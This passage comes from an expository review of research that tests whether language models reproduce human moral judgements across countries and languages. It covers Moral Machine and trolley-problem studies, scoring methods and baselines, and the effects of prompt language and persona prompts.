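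This weakness affects real results. Dao-Sy and colleagues divided the gap between the two options by 8 in seven unmodified models, which makes the models less decisive without changing which option they prefer. For example, a gap of 2 becomes 0.25, and a probability of 0.88 becomes 0.56. The misalignment score fell for all seven models. For four of them, it fell below the score from the paper's own method, which builds a panel of simulated respondents for each country. A lower score therefore need not mean that a model has learned anything about a country. The number 8 was chosen using the human data, so this adjustment is not a practical way to simulate anyone.

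### Correlation and distances between distributions

Correlation measures whether a model ranks the attributes as people do. It does not depend on how strong the preferences are, so moderate answers do not score higher. In the example above, none of the three rules has a correlation with people's preferences, because a list of identical numbers has no ranking.

Correlation, by contrast, does not detect a uniform gap between a model's rates and people's. If a model's rates were each 0.30 below the human ones in the table, the correlation would be 1, but the model would be indifferent between humans and pets and would favour the side that only a minority of people favour on the other five attributes. In practice, too, one measure can improve without the other. The panel method of Dao-Sy and colleagues reduced the misalignment score of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.85 to 0.67, while its average correlation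 with the human rates stayed at about zero. The model still spared the larger group far less often than people do.

To measure differences between countries, researchers need to take one attribute, such as age, and correlate the model's rates with people's across many countries. A correlation across six attributes does not measure these differences.

A third approach compares whole distributions of answers. For a choice between two options, the sparing rate already determines the distribution, so this adds little. It matters for rating scales, where a model can match a country's average and still lose the disagreement behind it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence captures that loss:

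KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of answer x in the two distributions. The divergence is infinite if any answer has a positive share in P but a share of zero in Q. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

Measures of this kind can still give a good score to a model that favours no option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and found that, on average, models' answers were no closer to the US census than to an even split across the options. The models appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly split. In a cross-cultural comparison, a model may therefore seem closer to one country than another only because people in the first country disagree more.

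### Three controls for a fair test

The first control is a coin-flip baseline. Its real value follows from the national AMCEs in the Moral Machine, because a coin-flipper's error on each attribute is half the AMCE. The middle of each attribute's range across countries is about 0.5 for species, number and age, 0.35 for status, and 0.15 for gender and fitness. A coin-flipper would therefore score about 0.48 in a typical country:

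½ × √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.48

Using the lowest and highest values in every range gives limits of about 0.34 and 0.63. The best of the 19 models that Jin and colleagues tested scored 0.55 overall, so flipping a coin would probably have scored better than all of them. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend a related control, in which researchers make the unmodified model less decisive by an amount chosen without looking at the human answers.

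The second control is a global-average baseline, which gives every country the same worldwide human rates. It is much harder to beat. If the worldwide rates lie near the middle of the national ranges, even a country at the edge of all six ranges would be only about 0.17 away from the baseline. This baseline needs survey data, so a simulation that scores worse than it could still be useful for questions nobody has surveyed. A version without human data replaces each country's simulated rates with the model's average over all countries. If the scores do not get worse, the differences the model produced between countries were not improving its accuracy.

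The third is a swapped-country test. Researchers can give the model a persona prompt for Brazil and score its answers against those of people in Japan, or they can repeatedly reassign countries at random and compare the model's existing answers with the human rates for the reassigned countries. Dao-Sy and colleagues ran both versions and found at most a modest benefit from using the right country. If simulated Japanese respondents match people in Brazil as well as they match people in Japan, a low misalignment score reflects preferences common to both countries, or moderate answers.

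## What models judge by default and in different languages

A model's default judgement is the one it gives when the prompt mentions no country or persona. For a simulation to work, a persona prompt or a change of language has to move the model from this default to the views of the people it should imitate. If neither changes the judgement, the model gives the same answer for every country.

### Shared, exaggerated and reversed preferences

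*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) is the broadest test of models' default judgements, covering 52 models from 2023 and 2024. Each model read between 5,000 and 50,000 Moral Machine dilemmas in English and picked "Case 1" or "Case 2". The dilemmas varied all nine attributes, including swerving, passengers and crossing signals. The experiment follows a smaller study by Takemoto, in which the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 often matched people's.

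Many of the models share the two strongest human preferences, for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. The table converts some of the AMCEs into approximate sparing rates.

| Spared | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 80% | over 95% | 95% |
| more lives over fewer | 80% | over 95% | 85% |
| legal over illegal crossers | 65–70% | 80% | 90% |
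| pedestrians over passengers | 55% | 75% | over 75% |
| women over men | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| the fit over the large | 60% | 45% | 45% |

GPT-4 has the same preferences as people on the first five attributes, but holds them more strongly. On fitness, it slightly prefers to spare the less fit, unlike people. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed human preferences more strongly. They spared the fit in about 25% of cases and people of higher status in about 35%, compared with 60% and 65% for people.

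Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models learn protective principles from their training data, such as "women and children first", and apply them too rigidly. This would explain why models strongly favour women and tend to favour large or poor people, but not the results for age. Most GPT-4o models spared the young only about 60% of the time, compared with 75% for people, and the later versions of GPT-3.5 hardly favoured the young.

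The study summarises each model by the straight-line distance between its nine AMCEs and people's. This distance differs from the misalignment score because it covers three more attributes and because a gap between two AMCEs is twice the gap between the sparing rates. Choosing at random would give a distance of about 1.1 to 1.2. The closest model, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, had a distance of 0.6. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, so a typical open model was no closer to people than random choice.

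### Model size and updates

Among the open models, larger ones tended to judge more like people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between model size and distance from human judgements. The Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of those with 1 to 8 billion had distances of 1.1 to 1.6. Some small models lacked even the basic preferences. For example, Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters tended to spare the smaller group.

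Models of the same size can differ greatly, so size is only part of the explanation. Llama 3 8B was 0.8 away from human judgements, and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, was 1.6 away. Updates also made Gemma 2B and Claude Haiku worse, while Claude Sonnet improved between versions 3 and 3.5.

One update to Gemini 1.5 Flash raised the rate at which it spared pedestrians from about 15% to about 85%. Across all the countries in the Moral Machine, that rate ranges only from about 50% to 60%. Updating a model can therefore change a result far more than switching from one country's respondents to another's, so we can't assume that any of these model results hold for current models.

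### Defaults on trolley cases

Saving more lives is one of nine preferences in the Moral Machine, but in the classic trolley cases it conflicts with a prohibition on killing. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, repeating each 25 to 100 times. The models were substantially more utilitarian than people, meaning they more often chose whatever saved the most lives.

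The researchers then told the models which principle to apply. GPT-3.5 responded to the instruction but often refused to decide. GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds, under which some acts are wrong however many lives they save. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but would not balance the two principles when asked to. Many real respondents hold both principles, approving of the sacrifice in Switch and rejecting it in Footbridge, so a model that does not balance them on request may also fail to do so when simulating such a person.

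A later version of the study adds four models from other developers. According to its abstract, which Roth (2026) reproduces in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias and responded little to instructions. Newer models therefore differ from one another, and GPT-4's excess utilitarianism is not a fixed property of language models.

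Models can still agree on easy cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, again including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all judged it permissible to pull the lever in Switch and described their reasoning as utilitarian. Most people agree, but 19% would not divert the trolley, and none of the five models gave that answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence at only 3 out of 5, so a yes-or-no answer may hide some doubt.

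### Dilemmas that divide people

Leaving out the minority's view matters most when the minority is large. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) took 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, they asked ten models for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable.

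The best single models, all from OpenAI, were off by 0.25 on average. The match was good where nearly everyone agreed, but the GPT models were off by about 0.34 where people split about evenly, as if people had divided 50–50 and the model 84–16. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced this error only to about 0.30.

The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most frequent values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all value mentions, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Reddit users are not a representative sample of any country, so the exact figures may not carry over to a cross-cultural survey. The pattern is still a problem for simulating Footbridge, which divides people almost evenly.

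Forced choices also hide a difference in how often models and people express indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* asked models which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given details such as their age, drinking habits and number of dependents. It compared their answers with those of hundreds of people from earlier studies. The models tended to base their choice on one trait, such as drinking, while people balanced several. Some versions also offered the option of flipping a coin. The models almost never chose it, although people often express indecision in such cases.

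Undecided visitors to the Moral Machine still have to choose, which pulls a sparing rate towards 50%. A model that always picks the same side of a dilemma will not reproduce that effect. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) also identifies overconfidence as a source of mismatch with the Moral Machine data.

### MultiTP in 107 languages

The simplest way to prompt a model to answer like people from another culture is to ask the question in their language. The idea is that Japanese text mostly comes from Japanese people, so a model continuing it should produce judgements more like theirs. MultiTP, the set of translated Moral Machine dilemmas, tests this on the largest scale, with 98,440 prompts in 107 languages. To reduce refusals, Jin and colleagues wrote the start of the answer, so the model only had to complete it with one of the two groups.

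Nineteen models, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, answered the prompts. Each model's misalignment score is an average over all languages, with more weight given to languages with more speakers. Only three models scored below 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B (0.55), Llama 3 70B (0.56) and Llama 3 8B (0.57). GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o Mini was the most misaligned at 1.45.

GPT-4 looks much worse here than in Ahmad and Takemoto's study, which tested the same June 2023 version. There, the GPT-4 models were 0.6 to 0.8 away from people, equivalent to 0.3 to 0.4 in sparing rates, even though that distance covers more attributes. The gap may come from the other languages, the temperature of zero or the different wording, so a model's measured default depends on how it is tested.

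On average, Llama 3.1 70B's answers were close to people's on most attributes. It spared the young in 76% of dilemmas, the larger group in 80% and people of higher status in 66%. Its one large error was on gender, where it spared women in 85% of dilemmas, about 30 percentage points more than people do. Across models, a stronger preference for women also tended to go with a higher misalignment score. The correlation was 0.87, the strongest for any attribute.

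Jin and colleagues found that each model's preferences varied across the 107 languages, with standard deviations from 14.7 to 24.7 percentage points. Even if those figures combine the spread over all six attributes, the spread is still 6 to 10 points per attribute. Among people, nearly every country's rate of sparing the young is within about five points of the worldwide rate. The models' preferences therefore appear to vary more between languages than people's do between countries.

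This variation between languages seems to make the match with human judgements worse. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.55, where a lower score means a closer match. If it had given its average sparing rates in every language, it would have scored roughly 0.33 against the worldwide human rates, and at most about 0.50 even against a country at the edge of every human range. The calculation is rough, because the published averages may weight the languages differently from the score.

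### Why the languages group as they do

For each of several models, Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four clusters by how similar the model's answers were. In one of Llama 3.1 70B's clusters, which includes Georgian, Filipino, Tamil and Dutch, the model valued humans less relative to pets than in the other clusters, where it always spared the humans. German is in a second cluster with Bengali and Swahili, and English is in a third with Arabic, Korean and Chinese. These clusters do not resemble the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters in the human data.

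The differences between languages also change from model to model. GPT-4 puts Spanish in a small cluster with Latin, Tajik and Cebuano, while GPT-3 puts Hindi and Serbian in a cluster of their own. If the differences came from the speakers' cultures, different models should group the languages in roughly the same way.

Part of the variation between languages probably comes from wording rather than culture, because translating a prompt also rewords it, and rewording alone changes answers. In a test of two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, two paraphrases of the same prompt produced the same choice only 81% of the time. To attribute a difference between Dutch and German answers to language, a researcher would have to show that it is larger than the difference between answers to two German paraphrases.

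Translation errors may contribute too. The dilemmas were translated with Google Translate, and raters checked the translations in 44 languages. Most translations scored well, but Polish, Albanian and Amharic averaged below 2.5 on a five-point scale. Eleven of the languages, including Polish and Amharic, had only one rater.

For all 19 models, the correlation between a language's misalignment score and its number of speakers was close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against the "language inequality" hypothesis that models align better with people in widely used languages.

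There are two reasons to doubt this. The number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a model has learned from, since some widely spoken languages have little text online. Equal scores across languages also don't show equal understanding, because random answers score about 0.48, so a model that barely understood a language could score higher in it than in English.

### From languages to countries

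MultiTP records the models' answers by language, but the Moral Machine records people's answers by country. To match languages to countries, Jin and colleagues listed each country's main languages from Wikipedia. For a country with several, they suggest averaging the misalignment scores of its languages, weighted by the number of people who speak each as their first language. Belgium's score, for example, would combine the scores for Dutch, French and German.

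The most serious weakness of this method is that many countries share a language. It assigns the same Spanish answers to Spain, Mexico, Argentina and a dozen other countries, so it cannot capture differences between their people's judgements, however large. The translation tool did not distinguish dialects, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to draw precise conclusions about countries.

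The list also leaves out languages that most of a country's people speak. It gives only English for Rwanda, where nearly everyone's first language is Kinyarwanda.

Averaging scores across languages can also overstate a model's error for a country. Suppose half of a country speaks one language and half another, and the model spares the young 20 points too often in the first and 20 points too rarely in the second. Its average answer for the country is exactly right, but the average of the two errors is still 20 points. A better method would average the sparing rates first and then compare the result with people's.

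### Ten languages and one contradictory model

A smaller study, *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024), avoided machine translation by using the Moral Machine's own texts. It generated 6,500 dilemmas with the website's code and gave them to 12 models in the site's ten languages. It dropped five models because they rarely or never gave a usable answer, including all three versions of Llama 2, which refused every time. Another three answered roughly at random. That left Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.

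The models' answers depended on the language but did not reproduce the human clusters. The Southern cluster stands out in the human data, but in every model the answers in Spanish, the only language assigned to that cluster, were too similar to those in other languages to form a separate group. The assignment is crude because Vida and colleagues put each language in the cluster with the most countries where it is official. French therefore counts as Western, although France belongs to the Southern cluster.

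Llama 3 70B matches human preferences worst of all the models in this study. It prefers to spare fewer lives over more, pets over humans, and people of lower status over those of higher status. In MultiTP, however, the same model is one of the closest matches, sparing humans in 94% of dilemmas and the larger group in 83%.

The prompts may explain this reversal. Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose between two scenarios, each describing who would be hit. MultiTP asked whom the car should save. If the model answered Vida and colleagues' prompt by picking the group to save instead of the group to hit, its preferences would appear reversed. Vida and colleagues did not test this, though they suspect that wording explains a similar conflict with Takemoto's results for GPT-3.5. Until someone tests it, the reversed preferences are weak evidence about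 what Llama 3 70B favours.

### Varying with language and varying as speakers do

A model's answers can change with the language without matching the differences between the people who speak those languages. Suppose that 70% of people in one country and 80% in another would spare the young. A model that spares them 90% of the time in the first country's language and 60% in the second's has reversed the difference and tripled its size.

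The condition under which such sensitivity helps can be stated exactly. Set aside any error in the overall average, which a researcher could correct. The mean squared error in the countries' rates is then:

Error = σₘ² + σₕ² − 2rσₘσₕ

σₘ is the standard deviation of the model's rates across countries, σₕ is the standard deviation of people's rates, and r is the correlation between the two sets of rates. A model that gives every country the same answer has σₘ = 0, so its error is σₕ². Varying the answers by country reduces the error only if r is greater than σₘ / (2σₕ). If the model's rates vary as much as people's, r must exceed 0.5. If they vary more than twice as much, even a perfect correlation isn't enough unless the model's differences between countries are first scaled down.

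The study by Hatemo and colleagues allows this test on the classic trolley cases. They questioned three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in the languages of six countries. Each prompt also told the model to answer as someone of the matching nationality, so the study cannot separate the effects of language and persona. The table shows how many would push the man in Footbridge, calculated from the published differences between models and people.

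| Nationality | People | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 55% | 59% | 61% | 27% |
| Brazilian | 54% | 50% | 91% | 28% |
| French | 46% | 81% | 29% | 17% |
| German | 46% | 48% | 68% | 67% |
| Russian | 43% | 57% | 74% | 47% |
| Spanish | 46% | 35% | 78% | 27% |

People's rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 points across the six nationalities. The models' rates vary more than three times as much, with standard deviations of 14 points for Llama, 17 for Qwen and 19 for Mistral. Their correlations with people's rates are −0.03, −0.40 and 0.20 respectively. Six countries are too few to estimate a correlation well. But the models' rates vary so much that, once the overall average was corrected, each model would have been more accurate giving the same rate for all six, whatever the correlation.

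Qwen also got the order of the cases wrong. For every nationality, it approved of the sacrifice more often in Loop than in Switch, whereas people in all 42 countries of the Moral Machine's trolley study did the reverse. As a Brazilian answering in Portuguese, it diverted the trolley in 84% of Loop cases but only 21% of Switch cases. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may well do better, but the results show that a model can respond strongly to a nationality and its language without reproducing even the direction of people's preference.

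### Cultural explanations without human answers

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, translated two sets of English moral questions into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu and gave them to seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The answers in Hindi and Urdu stood out from the rest. The models' explanations appealed more to duty and divine command in those two languages, and more to consequences and social agreement in English and Spanish. Farid and colleagues connect this to surveys in which South Asians put more weight on authority and loyalty, but the difference may have other causes.

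The cultural explanation is possible, but the study cannot confirm it because it has no answers from Hindi or Urdu speakers to the same questions. The models followed instructions less reliably in Hindi and Urdu, which suggests weaker comprehension, so a simpler explanation is that they misread some of the questions. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the models' explanations, and it may have its own associations between languages and values.

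The models agreed best with the answer key in English, but the key came from English-language datasets. Without human answers in Hindi, we can't tell whether a model's Hindi answer that differs from the key is an error or an accurate reflection of what Hindi speakers think.

### Whose values the answers resemble

Ahmad and Takemoto suspect that models' exaggerated preference for saving more lives comes from Western values in the training data. Their comparison cannot show this, because it uses worldwide human averages. Researchers have to compare a model's judgements with those of people in many separate countries to find out whose views it resembles.

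Earlier research, almost all of it in English, had found that models reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested whether other languages would change that, using 13 questions from two large international surveys of values. The questions ask whether acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion or divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o Mini answered each question ten times in every language, in the surveys' own wording. For countries with several languages, the researchers weighted the answers by how many survey interviews had been conducted in each language.

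GPT-4o Mini's answers varied substantially between languages, but they matched people's judgements best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Switching to the local language did not remove the Western bias. The differences between WEIRD countries and the rest shrank, although differences within each group tended to grow slightly.

The shrinkage came mainly from questions about personal morality, such as homosexuality, abortion, divorce and euthanasia. People's views on these differ widely between countries, but GPT-4o Mini's answers stayed close to the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. In almost every language, it condemned civic offences such as taking bribes or avoiding fares, and did so more strictly than people do. Its answers on political violence ranged from rejection to partial acceptance depending on the language, although people in nearly all countries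 reject it.

Some of the variation is lost because the method again gives countries with the same language the same answers, so Egypt, Iraq, Morocco and Tunisia all get the Arabic ones. That cannot explain why the answers on personal morality are so similar across different languages, or why those on political violence are not. The questions are also not trolley problems, and another model might preserve more of the differences, since GPT-4o Mini was the worst of the 19 models in MultiTP. Even so, a single measure of sensitivity to language is not enough, because on the same survey GPT-4o Mini varied too little between countries that disagree on abortion and divorce and too much between countries that agree on political violence.

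## Giving one model the identity of a person from a country

The language of a prompt identifies a country only loosely, since the same Spanish answers have to represent Spain, Mexico and Argentina. A persona prompt can name the country and add an age, a religion or a political view. But a label such as "Japanese" affects the model's prediction through the text in which that word tends to appear, and people who are not Japanese wrote some of that text.

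### Text by a group and text about it

People rarely mention their own nationality when they write. A teacher in Osaka who complains online about her neighbours has no reason to say that she is Japanese, but a foreign travel writer describing her has reason to mention it. A model prompted with "You are Japanese" may therefore draw heavily on outsiders' descriptions of Japanese people.

A simplified, invented example shows how much text written by outsiders could skew a model's answers. Suppose 55% of people in a country would push the man in Footbridge, but outsiders write as if only 20% would. If outsiders wrote four-fifths of the text associated with the country, a model that reproduced this mixture would push him in 27% of cases (0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 20).

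Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this idea on 16 identities in the United States, such as White men, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. They collected answers from 3,200 participants, who were either members of each group or outsiders imitating them. Then they gave the same identities to four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and measured whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the imitators'.

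When asked what it is like to have the identity, models playing a White person gave answers significantly closer to those of the imitators in 23 of 24 comparisons, and models playing a person with impaired vision did so in 18 of 24. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in the second role, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

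Replacing the identity label with a name helped somewhat. Models told to answer as "Darnell Pierre" often came closer to what Black men wrote than models told to answer as "a Black man", probably because names appear alongside text people wrote themselves. A researcher could try a typical Japanese name in place of the word "Japanese", but Wang and colleagues tested names only for Black and White Americans.

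### Fourteen personas in the Moral Machine

Kim and colleagues found that personas had large effects on choices between two groups of pedestrians, even though this task is also constrained. They gave three models 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, once without a persona and once with each of 14 personas, arranged in seven contrasting pairs. The models were GPT-4o from May 2024, GPT-3.5 from June 2023 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

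Each prompt opened with a sentence such as "You are a conservative person" and included an instruction to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities, but it did not mention values. The Western personas covered ten nationalities, including American and Polish, and the Eastern personas covered another ten, including Japanese and Emirati.

The table gives the distance between each model and the matching human group, measured over nine AMCEs as in Ahmad and Takemoto's study, so random choice again scores about 1.1 to 1.2. The first row compares the model without a persona to all participants together.

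| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Western | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Eastern | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Older (32–75) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| Younger (18–21) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.32 |
| Man | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| Woman | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| High school education | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| PhD | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Income over $80,000 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
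| Income under $10,000 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Conservative | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Progressive | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Non-religious | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Very religious | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.31 |

With a persona, GPT-3.5 came closer to the matching group in 13 of 14 cases, Llama 2 in seven and GPT-4o in six. Llama 2 was never much better than random choice, and with a persona it refused or gave no clear answer most of the time. It made a valid choice in 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but in only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person.

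All four distances fell when the two GPT models used regional personas, but the personas may not be the reason, because the human target changed along with the prompt. Eastern participants have a weaker preference for the young than others do, and so do most GPT-4o models, so GPT-4o may have been closer to Eastern participants even without an Eastern persona. Scoring the default model against Eastern participants, and the Eastern persona against Western ones, would show whether the persona made the difference. The regions are also too broad to test national differences. The Western personas include Brazilians, whom Awad and colleagues placed in the Southern cluster, and a single Eastern average cannot show whether a model distinguishes Japan from Indonesia.

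Kim and colleagues' clearest result is that the two personas in a pair were generally further apart than the corresponding groups of people. Among people, age and gender made the most difference, and politics made little. Among the models, the gap was especially large between the political personas. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, which would correspond to a difference of 24 percentage points in sparing rates if it came entirely from one attribute.

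Most of GPT-4o's political shift was in how it weighed social status. Its conservative persona favoured people of higher status, while its progressive persona favoured those of lower status, which no human group did. A preference can reverse like this if the model's default preference is weak and the gap between the personas is wide. For example, if a model spared the executive over the homeless person 55% of the time by default, a 24-point gap centred on that rate would put the conservative persona at 67% and the progressive one at 43%.

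GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reversed preferences more often, and about a fifth of their decisions went against people's. Almost any persona moved them towards sparing pedestrians, fit people and those of higher status, and away from sparing women, humans and the young. Part of the apparent effect of a Japanese or religious persona therefore comes from playing any role at all. This may also explain why nearly every persona improved GPT-3.5's score.

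Kim and colleagues used only one wording for the personas, and all three models are old. The shifts may well differ in size in current models. The study's method is still useful for checking them, because it compares a trait's effect on the model with its effect on people.

### Why personas exaggerate

People exaggerate group differences too. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012) asked Americans to fill in a moral questionnaire as a typical conservative would. On a scale from 0 to 5, their answers averaged 2.46 for the importance of preventing harm, while actual conservatives averaged 3.43. A model trained on what people write about conservatives would probably pick up the same error.

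Persona prompts may exaggerate differences between groups partly because they give only a few traits. Two women of the same age in the same town differ in upbringing, work and temperament, and these differences usually outweigh the average effect of being a woman. A persona prompt leaves them out, so the few traits it includes have to account for nearly all the variation between simulated respondents.

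*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (2026) simulated the Global Preference Survey, a study of economic attitudes in 76 countries. It used models from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce eight sets of answers, each simulating about 70,000 real participants individually. The prompts gave each person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skills. Women in the survey scored 0.10 higher than men on altruism, but in the simulations the gap was 0.42 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The effect of mathematical skill on willingness to take risks was about four times as strong in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

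Demographic labels can exaggerate differences on one kind of dilemma but fail to produce them on classic trolley cases. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports that GPT-3.5 gave nearly uniform answers to Footbridge, even when asked to answer as people with random combinations of traits, such as a Black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree.

### Country averages and spread

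Errors that differ by country matter most in a cross-cultural comparison. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, found such errors in models' estimates of moral values. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers compared these estimates with answers from 90,802 people and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

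The GPT models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Among the individual values, the models tended to rate care too high and purity too low.

Zewail and colleagues also prompted the models in local languages and compared the results with answers from another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. The models still underestimated non-Western values. The main human sample was recruited online, so it probably overrepresents educated and globally connected people. If such people hold more Western values than their compatriots, the models' underestimates would be even larger compared with a representative sample.

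The stereotypes also appear when a model is asked to make a prediction about a population, as in this experiment, rather than to play a character. The results do not translate directly into sparing rates, since someone can value purity highly and still divert the trolley.

The simulated Global Preference Survey assigned roles to the models in each country's language. It covered six preferences: risk-taking, patience, altruism, trust, willingness to return favours, and willingness to punish unfairness. The models simulated individuals better than countries. Within a country, simulated and real answers were positively correlated in 85% of cases, but in only 51% for trust. The correlations were modest and came mostly from age, gender and cognitive skills.

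When the researchers grouped people by these three characteristics, the models correctly reproduced whether the groups differed and in which direction in 77% of comparisons. When they grouped countries by cultural measures, such as individualism or respect for hierarchy, the figure fell to 50%.

Comparing country averages is a stricter test. Earlier research had found 35 relationships between countries' average preferences and features such as wealth, religion or geography. GPT-4o reproduced 13 of them, more than any other model, and GPT-4o mini reproduced one. One of the 35 is that people in richer countries tend to be more patient, with a correlation of 0.63. In the simulations, the correlation was 0.29 for GPT-4o and −0.29 for GPT-3.5, meaning that GPT-3.5's simulated people tended to be less patient in richer countries.

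GPT-4o mini reproduced seven relationships when prompted in English and one when prompted in local languages. A programming error that discarded some answers of zero in the local-language run may explain part of the gap, but the result does not support the idea that prompting in local languages makes a persona more authentic.

Simulating more respondents would not have corrected the country averages. When the researchers randomly split each country's simulated respondents in two, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.99, so the averages were stable, though often wrong. They were more accurate for richer countries, while population and the number of internet users made little difference.

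The models' answers also varied much less within each country than people's did. On average, the models produced only a quarter as many distinct scores as people in the same country. Trust is the cleanest comparison because it was measured by a single question with 11 possible answers. Even there, GPT-3.5, the most varied model, covered only about 65% of the range of answers that people gave. Counting distinct answers is a crude measure of disagreement because it ignores how many people chose each one, but every model gave fewer distinct answers than people did on every preference.

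### How far newer models move

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much personas change the answers of 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, to a 30-item moral questionnaire. Each model played 100 characters and answered every item ten times as each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

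Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings on an item, averaged over all items. It ranged only from about 0.66 to 1.04 across models, so every model changed its answers considerably with the character. Robustness is the inverse of the typical standard deviation of a model's ratings when it repeats an item as the same character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, which corresponds to a deviation of less than 0.01 points. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 scored about 3.3, which corresponds to a deviation of about 0.3 points.

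High robustness is useful if a persona describes one particular person, who presumably would not change her mind within minutes. It is a drawback if the persona is only "a person from Japan" and the researcher hopes that repeated answers will reproduce disagreement among Japanese people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would give almost the same answer every time. The temperature of 0.1 reduced variation in all the models, but the differences between them are large enough to matter when choosing one for a simulation.

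Costa and colleagues did not compare the characters with real people. Their results show that newer models respond to personas, but not whether the models answer as the people described would.

### Personas built from values and individual records

If demographic labels are poor guides to moral views, a persona could state those views directly. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) chose ten variables from the World Values Survey, including religiosity, trust, national pride and attitudes to gender equality. They used the open model gpt-oss-20B to generate one persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of these variables, then had a model answer survey questions as each persona.

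Without a persona, the model's answers fell in the secular and self-expressive part of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The personas spread its answers over a much wider area, and Greco and colleagues report that the distributions broadly followed those of human groups. This is evidence that giving a model detailed values can move its answers well away from its default.

The comparison on the map is weaker evidence that the model understands culture. The personas already specified happiness, trust and national pride, which are three of the ten indicators that determine a position on the map, so the model was given part of the answer. The human groups were defined by continent, education and type of residential area, so the comparison did not test countries. For moral values, the study compared the personas' answers with scores that another language model had assigned to each cultural variable and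 anthropologists had then reviewed. Comparing them with human answers would be a stronger test.

The personas also do not represent a real population, because each combination of values appears once, however rare it is in reality. To simulate a country, a researcher has to draw combinations in the proportions found among its people before combining the simulated responses. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with value profiles taken from survey answers.

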